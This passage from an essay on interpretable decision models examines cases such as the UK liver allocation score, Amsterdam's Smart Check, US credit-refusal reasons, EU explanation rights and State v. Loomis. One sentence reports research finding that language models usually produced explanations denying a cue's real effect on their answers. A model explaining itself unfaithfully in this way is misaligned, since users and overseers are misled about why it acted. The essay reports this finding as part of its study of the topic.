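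Narayanan and colleagues recount that the score used to allocate livers in the UK expected patients with cancer to survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the problem in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They also think the fault may have gone unnoticed for so long because the scheme used two sets of models, so detecting it required a simulated population of patients.

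According to a reader's comment under the essay, Raj and colleagues defended the scheme in a published reply, arguing that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify lower priority for some of them, but doctors would presumably want to set that priority deliberately rather than have it result from a mismatch between two datasets. The critics responded in Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*.

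NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022, about four years after the scheme began and some months before the letter appeared. In May 2023 it also changed the non-cancer models, setting the weight on whether the patient was already in hospital to zero, although this factor had been statistically significant. This is the same kind of repair as deleting dependents from the kidney formula, and it shows that a score need not count a factor just because it helps predict survival.

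### Age and the five-year limit

The score also counts survival only up to five years, a problem that does not come from any of its coefficients. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, the designers lacked longer-term data, and the limit makes the score underestimate how much younger patients gain. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

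Two invented patients show what the limit does. Without a transplant, the younger would live three years and the older one year. With a transplant, the younger would live 40 years and the older 12. Both would probably survive the first five years, so the score credits each with about 4.5 years after the transplant:

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained over a lifetime | 37 | 11 |
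| Years gained under the limit | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The limit reverses the order. The patient organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, which found the same pattern in the real score. These are the study's median figures, in days:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
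| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant differ by only 26 days, so almost all of the gap comes from the predictions without one. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mainly measures how urgently patients need a liver, although its designers had justified it on the grounds that it could also account for survival after the transplant.

Some would see no fault in these figures, because giving priority to the people who will die soonest is a respectable moral principle. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that under the scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018 while survival after a transplant did not get worse. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that better assessment of need, or the move from regional to national offering, explains the improvement. But NHS Blood and Transplant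 also wanted to increase the years of life gained, and a score that leaves out everything after the fifth year serves that aim badly.

According to Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group told the authorities in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would undervalue transplants for younger patients. The group could work this out from what the designers proposed to predict, without seeing any coefficients. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public information about the score focused on its list of features, even though what a model predicts often matters more for fairness.

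Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions, found the effect by testing, according to a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 that Narayanan and colleagues retell. When she asked the health service how the score worked, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. From its answers she could see how the score worked for a patient like her, without following the regression models behind it.

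### The review of the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025, and in March the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The seven organisations replied in April, asking for a review of the calculation by independent experts, a clear public account of it, and another look at the weight given to age. They also asked whether the 2022 change had helped patients with cancer, and complained that the weights of the score's variables were still unclear seven years after the scheme began.

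The review committee presented draft recommendations in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, shows how far they went:

- The revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- The measure of need should include quality of life, and not only the risk of death.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

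PSC Support also pointed to a passage in the draft about earlier changes to the scheme. The authorities had agreed to these changes but still had not made them more than five years later.

Manas (2025) announced in the December 2025 and January 2026 *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter about implausible outputs, is one of the two people who will lead the implementation. The authorities had thus accepted the need for a redesign, but had not yet carried it out more than ten years after the patient group's warning.

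### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried harder than most authorities to prevent unfairness. *MIT Technology Review*, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports jointly reported the case in June 2025. The city wanted a model, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud so that staff could investigate them. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind Caruana and his colleagues developed. Its features included applicants' assets and earlier benefit claims, and the city left out gender, nationality and age.

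The developers trained the model on past investigations and then checked which people with correct applications it would flag. It wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, presumably because some of the permitted features were proxies for that background. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others during training.

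Here is how one common form of reweighting works, again with invented numbers. Suppose that investigators found errors in 40 of 100 files from foreign nationals and 20 of 100 from Dutch nationals:

| | Files | Weight per file | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals, errors | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Foreign nationals, no errors | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |
| Dutch nationals, errors | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
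| Dutch nationals, no errors | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |

After weighting, errors are equally common in the two groups, so the program is less likely to treat a feature as suspicious just because it is more common among foreign nationals. The weights apply to files, not features, and do not appear in the finished model.

Reweighting reduced the bias in the developers' tests. But when the city tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also did no better than the city's staff at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project.

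A possible reason for the change is that the weights balanced old files, and the people investigated in those files may have differed from the new applicants in the 2023 pilot. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged applicants in each group.

The model's transparency did little to reveal this fault. The model had no term for gender or nationality, and its curves didn't show who would apply or whose applications would turn out to be correct. The city found the bias by checking outcomes for each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. But the readable model let the developers explain to officials what counted against an applicant, which was one reason to choose it.

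### Which faults a reader could have found

These records cover five faults, because the liver score had two:

| Fault | Readable in the model? | What revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowered pneumonia risk | Yes | A learned rule and the doctors' explanation | The team rejected the neural networks before use |
| A higher kidney estimate for Black patients | Yes | Nothing hid it | A race-free equation after 22 years |
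| A five-year limit on the benefit of a liver | Yes, in the definition of the score | A patient group's reading of the plan | A redesign still unfinished after ten years |
| Cancer raised predicted survival without a liver | Not in any one coefficient | Simulated patients | New estimates after about four years |
| Smart Check wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals | No | Outcomes in the pilot | The city stopped the project |

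Published cases can show how people found particular faults, but not what share of all faults people find or how often transparency works. The cases are a selected sample, since researchers and journalists write about a model because somebody found a fault in it. Faults that nobody notices go unrecorded, as do most models that work well. None of the four records includes an opaque model that people searched with equal care.

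Even the faults that were visible in the model could only be recognized with knowledge from outside it. Recognizing the fault in the asthma rule took doctors who knew where asthma patients went for treatment. To see the fault in the kidney factor, which looks like a technical adjustment, a reader has to connect it to the waiting list's cut-off of 20.

The weakness of outcome data is that people are subject to the model's decisions while the data accumulate. In the liver scheme, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score for three years. Amsterdam avoided most of this kind of harm by starting with a pilot. Simulation would have prevented more of it in the liver scheme, because changing one fact about an invented patient takes seconds and puts nobody at risk. A hospital that expects problems with a readable model therefore has good reason to test it on invented patients as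 well as read it.

### Who could correct the fault

How long each fault lasted depended more on who could act on it than on how easy it was to see. The pneumonia team was still choosing its model, so it could reject the neural networks without asking anyone else. Amsterdam owned Smart Check and could stop it. No single body controlled the kidney equations. Each laboratory and hospital chose its own, so persuading one did not change what the others used. The transplant network could set binding rules for every transplant hospital in the country, and it corrected waiting times within about two years of the task force's recommendation.

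A single group has authority over liver allocation. NHS Blood and Transplant states that its Liver Advisory Group writes the policy on its behalf. Yet the repairs proceeded at very different speeds. Setting the factor for hospital patients to zero required a discussion and a change to one number. Removing the five-year limit requires longer records of how patients fare and new predictions. It also requires deciding how much a year of life 20 years from now should count, which is a moral question that data can't answer.

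Patients had the least power. Meredith worked out how the score treated her, but her doctors could not override it and she had no way to appeal. PSC Support wants an appeals process introduced immediately, and argues that it can work only if patients can see and understand their scores.

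## How requirements differ between domains

Sarah Meredith wanted to know how the liver score applied to a patient like her. Her doctors needed to know when to distrust it, and the committee that reviewed the scheme needed to know how the score ranked everyone. A list of coefficients would suit the committee, but a doctor on a busy ward probably wouldn't read it, and Meredith learned more from a calculator.

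What people need from a model depends mainly on who they are, what they want to use their understanding for, and what form the input data takes. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know what to change or dispute, while a judge has to decide how seriously to take a risk score. Linear models and decision trees also need a short list of facts as input, which a loan application provides but a car's camera does not.

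Rudin says her definition of interpretability depends entirely on the domain. She finds short trees and additive models useful in medicine, criminal justice and energy, but advocates interpretable neural networks for images. When a statistician asked her whether a more complicated model can be easier to interpret, she agreed. In political polling, for example, if graduates answer surveys more readily than other people, adjusting for education complicates the pollster's model but makes its results easier to explain.

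### Minimum levels of interpretability

Vijayaraghavan and Badea try to turn this variation into a general rule. They propose a minimum level of interpretability for each type of artificial moral agent, meaning a program that makes moral decisions with some independence. The levels form a loose ladder:

1. An opaque model without explanations.
2. An opaque model with post-hoc explanations.
3. Algorithmic transparency, which strictly means a formal understanding of how the model learns. The paper also uses the term for rules or probabilistic limits that the model's behaviour obeys.
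4. Decomposability, where people have an intuitive explanation for every parameter and decision.

Kidney allocation illustrates the top two levels. A proof that greater urgency never lowers a patient's priority is a guarantee about behaviour, and a hospital could have that proof without knowing what each parameter does. A formula that adds 0.2 points per year of waiting is decomposable because anyone can explain what the 0.2 does.

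The minimum depends on the agent's purpose, its scale and the people involved:

| Type of agent | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Opaque | Explanations or sequences of decisions that stay consistent across important groups of people |
| Single purpose | Guarantees about behaviour |
| General purpose | The same guarantees, plus explanations as it works or decomposability for each task |
| Very large, or many agents acting together | Strong guarantees about behaviour |
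| Several groups of stakeholders | Intuitive explanations in both algorithmic and written form, suited to each group |

The reasoning is that an agent with more power to affect the world exposes people to more risk. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes a program that sorts news by how positive it is. The program probably needs no transparency if only that person uses it. If a company sells the same program to the public, it needs more scrutiny because it may contribute to echo chambers.

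The paper divides stakeholders into developers and end users. Both want to understand and trust the agent in the long run, but their immediate goals can differ. Developers can repair an agent by changing its training or objectives, which users can't do. Vijayaraghavan and Badea therefore want users to be able to get explanations and correct the agent in ordinary language. They think this would also make it harder for companies to exploit their customers' lack of knowledge, but they warn that such explanations are always simplifications.

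They also concede that people can trust an opaque agent enough for some narrow, well-defined tasks, although its opacity makes the risks much harder to assess and reduce. They present the scheme as provisional because the evidence is limited, and they expect the minimum levels to change.

The attention to context is sensible, but the ladder is a poor guide to debugging because it ranks the levels by how difficult they are to build, not by how well they help people find faults. Decomposability comes last because it is extremely difficult to achieve in a language model. In a kidney formula with three features it takes no extra work, so a hospital has no reason to accept a less demanding level.

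Purpose is also an unreliable measure of what is at stake. The kidney formula has a single purpose, so under the scheme it needs only guarantees about its behaviour. A general-purpose assistant that mostly suggests recipes would need more, even though a fault in the formula can kill a patient. A guarantee about urgency also would not reveal an improper weight on dependents. The paper's definition of scale includes an agent's capacity to act in the world, which partly answers this objection, but Vijayaraghavan and Badea admit that the term is nebulous.

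Written explanations have looked less dependable since the paper appeared. Blandfort and colleagues found that when a cue backfired, language models usually generated explanations denying its effect, so a user who relied on those explanations would look for the fault in the wrong place.

The division into developers and users also leaves out the patient, who neither built the formula nor uses it. People in this position hold most of the legal rights to an explanation.

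### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons, and they must be specific. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adds several details:

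- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

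These reasons are easy to produce from a linear model, because each factor has its own points. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose which factors to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 60:

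| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Years at address | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 35 | 61 | 74 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on debt (12 points) and years at address (9 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfalls are in income (18 points) and debt (14 points). A lender that gives two reasons will give a different pair depending on which comparison it uses. Both pairs are accurate and come from the same readable model, so even a linear model does not supply a unique explanation for a refusal.

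A decision tree can reject an applicant based on a single question, such as whether they have declared bankruptcy. The CFPB calls this an automatic denial and requires the lender to disclose the factor responsible. Some lenders score applicants and also have an employee assess them. If an applicant fails at one of these stages, the lender must give reasons from that stage.

The notices can help applicants find mistakes in their records, but they are much less useful for finding moral faults. An applicant who reads "length of residence" cannot tell whether the model penalises short stays or long ones, so would not discover that a weight had the wrong sign. A single applicant also cannot recognise a proxy, because that requires data on the lender's other applicants.

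Regulation B does not require lenders to use a transparent model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB warned lenders that a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency withdrew this circular and another on sample forms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but they now have less official guidance on how to do so with an opaque model. A method such as SHAP will always produce a list of factors, but the lender still has to make sure that the list describes what the model actually did.

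### Why a formula is not an explanation

European law has different requirements. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

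An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained itself properly. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was close to what an auditor of a linear model would want:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

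The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's assessment. CK could then check whether the agency's account was accurate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions about them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a company can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

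The kidney formula may be simple enough for a court to accept as part of an explanation, but most patients would find its consequences more useful than its weights. Suppose a patient scores 1.7 and needs a score of 2 to join the priority list. The hospital could tell her that any one of these changes would have been enough:

- one and a half more years on the waiting list
- three more years of expected life from the transplant
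- one dependent.

Each figure is the missing 0.3 points divided by a weight, with dependents rounded up to a whole person. With a tree, the hospital could compare the patient's path with nearby paths that lead to acceptance. With an opaque model, it could rerun the model with changes to her data, so the ruling does not require a transparent model.

An explanation like this can reveal a moral fault to someone who has never seen the weights. If the hospital has ruled that dependents must not count, a patient who learns that having a child would have put her on the list can object at once. But she has to trust that the explanation is true. CK had good reason not to trust the agency's information, because it contradicted the assessment the phone company had used.

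The formula would help with that problem, because a patient could enter her own data and see whether it produced her score. A formula can therefore be the best way to check an explanation, even if it is a bad explanation for most people.

Such checks remain possible under the ruling even when a company wants to keep its formula secret. The company must give the information it considers a trade secret to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An expert working for the authority could therefore examine the weights while the applicant receives a plain explanation. In the same ruling, the court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

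This right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not normally cover the decision of a doctor who treats a score as one factor among several. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow a score might therefore have to explain it.

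### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks and hospitals, to interpret their output and use it properly. Developers must also provide instructions that cover each system's characteristics, including its accuracy and known limitations.

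Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, people affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision.

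Neither article requires a linear model or a tree. A bank could probably comply with Article 13 by documenting a neural network well and training its staff to interpret the scores. Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision, which is much less than a full account of the model. A hospital might satisfy it without disclosing that each dependent is worth 0.5 points.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended dates, which work out as follows:

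| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for listed uses such as credit assessment and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 already applies because it is not among the postponed provisions. It may have little effect for now, since the right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. Systems already in use when that part takes effect will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. Until that part takes effect, courts may have to decide what Article 86 requires.

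According to the Act's preamble, the purpose of these explanations is to give people a basis for exercising their rights (Springlex, *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision*, 2024). The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so someone like CK would still rely on the GDPR.

Another change in the Omnibus may do more to help people find proxies. Finding a proxy for ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts as sensitive. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use such data to detect and correct bias. The EU has now extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, where using the data is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

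### Sentencing and *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a court accepted a risk score without seeing how it worked. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report from COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that Rudin criticises, rated him high-risk. The judge referred to the report when sentencing him to six years in prison.

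Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that owned COMPAS kept the weights secret. He also objected that the score relied on information about groups and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records the report used, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

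The court did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

A defendant who checks the answers can find errors in the data, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else, but can't find a moral fault in the weights. The warnings may make judges more cautious, but a judge who doesn't know how much sex contributed to a score can't correct for it. Under the approach of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company would at least have had to show the weights to a court or regulator.

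With Rudin's short rule list, Loomis could have seen which rule applied to him and argued that it was unfair. But the list only predicts whether someone will be arrested again. A judge also has to decide what punishment a person deserves for what he has already done, and a more readable prediction does not help with that.

### Clinical software and the case for opaque tools

American law on clinical software treats readability partly as an alternative to official review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software must not analyse medical images.

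The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the first of these conditions in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of any validation. It also treated urgent decisions differently, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review anything.

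A small linear model or tree can meet the condition quite easily if its features are familiar medical facts. Software that doesn't meet it is still legal, but its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. A hospital can therefore use an opaque tool to read scans if someone has tested it properly.

The philosopher Alex John London defends this kind of arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

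1. Doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken.
2. They have used treatments such as aspirin and lithium successfully for decades without knowing how they worked.
3. Plausible explanations have sometimes led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.
4. Good evidence that something works is therefore a better guide than an explanation of why it should.
5. So if an opaque system is more accurate than a readable one, insisting on the readable one may harm patients.

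London wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it is accurate and reliable. He does not think hospitals should trust a model just because it is accurate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that doctors who rely on black boxes can't give patients the information they need to share in decisions about their care. For example, a system might recommend surgery because it gives the longest expected survival. A patient who cares more about staying independent needs to know that this was the reason, because it may not be a good reason for her.

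The pneumonia model that would have sent people with asthma home is a harder case for London. He could rightly reply that a proper test would have measured what happened when doctors followed the model, not just how well it predicted old records. But reading the model's rule about asthma harmed nobody, whereas such a trial would have put patients with asthma at risk.

London's argument works best for tasks such as detecting cancer in a scan, where a later biopsy can show whether the system was right. It works less well for deciding who should receive a kidney, because no trial can settle how much a patient's dependents should count. Babic and colleagues' comparison with paracetamol is weaker here for the same reason.

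### Driving and general-purpose assistants

A self-driving car receives images and other sensor readings, so neural networks first have to identify the people and vehicles around it. A readable rule such as "brake if someone is in the way" will still fail if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

Nobody can review a self-driving car's decision while it is avoiding a collision. Engineers and regulators need to understand its behaviour beforehand, and investigators need a record of what it detected and did. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because this main standard concerns results, a company can work towards it with an opaque model if it has enough test evidence.

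Some moral rules for cars are easy to check. In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving ruled out choosing between potential victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. If a car's route planner receives only positions and speeds, it can't use a pedestrian's age directly. But the network that detects pedestrians might miss children more often than adults. Engineers would have to test for this, because it wouldn't appear in any readable rule about whom to protect.

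General-purpose assistants are harder still because they have no fixed task. The same language model might advise someone about caring for an elderly parent and help a company choose whom to interview. Since 2 August 2025, EU rules have required developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. These rules do not give users a right to an explanation of each answer.

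When a company uses an assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant becomes a system with one purpose, and the high-risk rules may apply. As in the example of the doctors' letters, the company could have the assistant extract facts from each application and use a readable formula to combine them. Someone who asks for advice about a parent has no such list of facts, and much of the advice may be about which facts matter.

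### The domains compared

In the following table, "readable model" means a linear model or decision tree of moderate size.

| Domain | Who needs to understand | What they need | Does a readable model supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ allocation | Committees, doctors and patients | The weights, each patient's result and a way to challenge it | Largely, but people still have to judge the weights and look for proxies |
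| Credit | Applicants and regulators | Accurate reasons, changes that would alter the result, and outcomes by group | Yes for the reasons and changes; outcomes require data |
| Welfare checks | Officials and people under investigation | Why the system flagged someone, and how often it wrongly flags each group | Only the first |
| Sentencing | Defendants and judges | The data and weights behind a risk score, and a justification for the punishment | Yes for the score, no for the justification |
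| Treatment advice | Doctors and patients | A basis that doctors can review and patients can compare with their own priorities | Often, if a few recorded facts are enough |
| Medical scans | Doctors and regulators | Evidence of accuracy for the specific task | Rarely, because the input is an image |
| Driving | Engineers, regulators and investigators | Safety tests and a record of what the car detected and did | Only for rules that apply after the car has identified its surroundings |
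| General-purpose assistants | Developers, users and people affected by the answers | Tests across many situations, and reliable reasons for important answers | Only for narrow tasks with a fixed list of facts |
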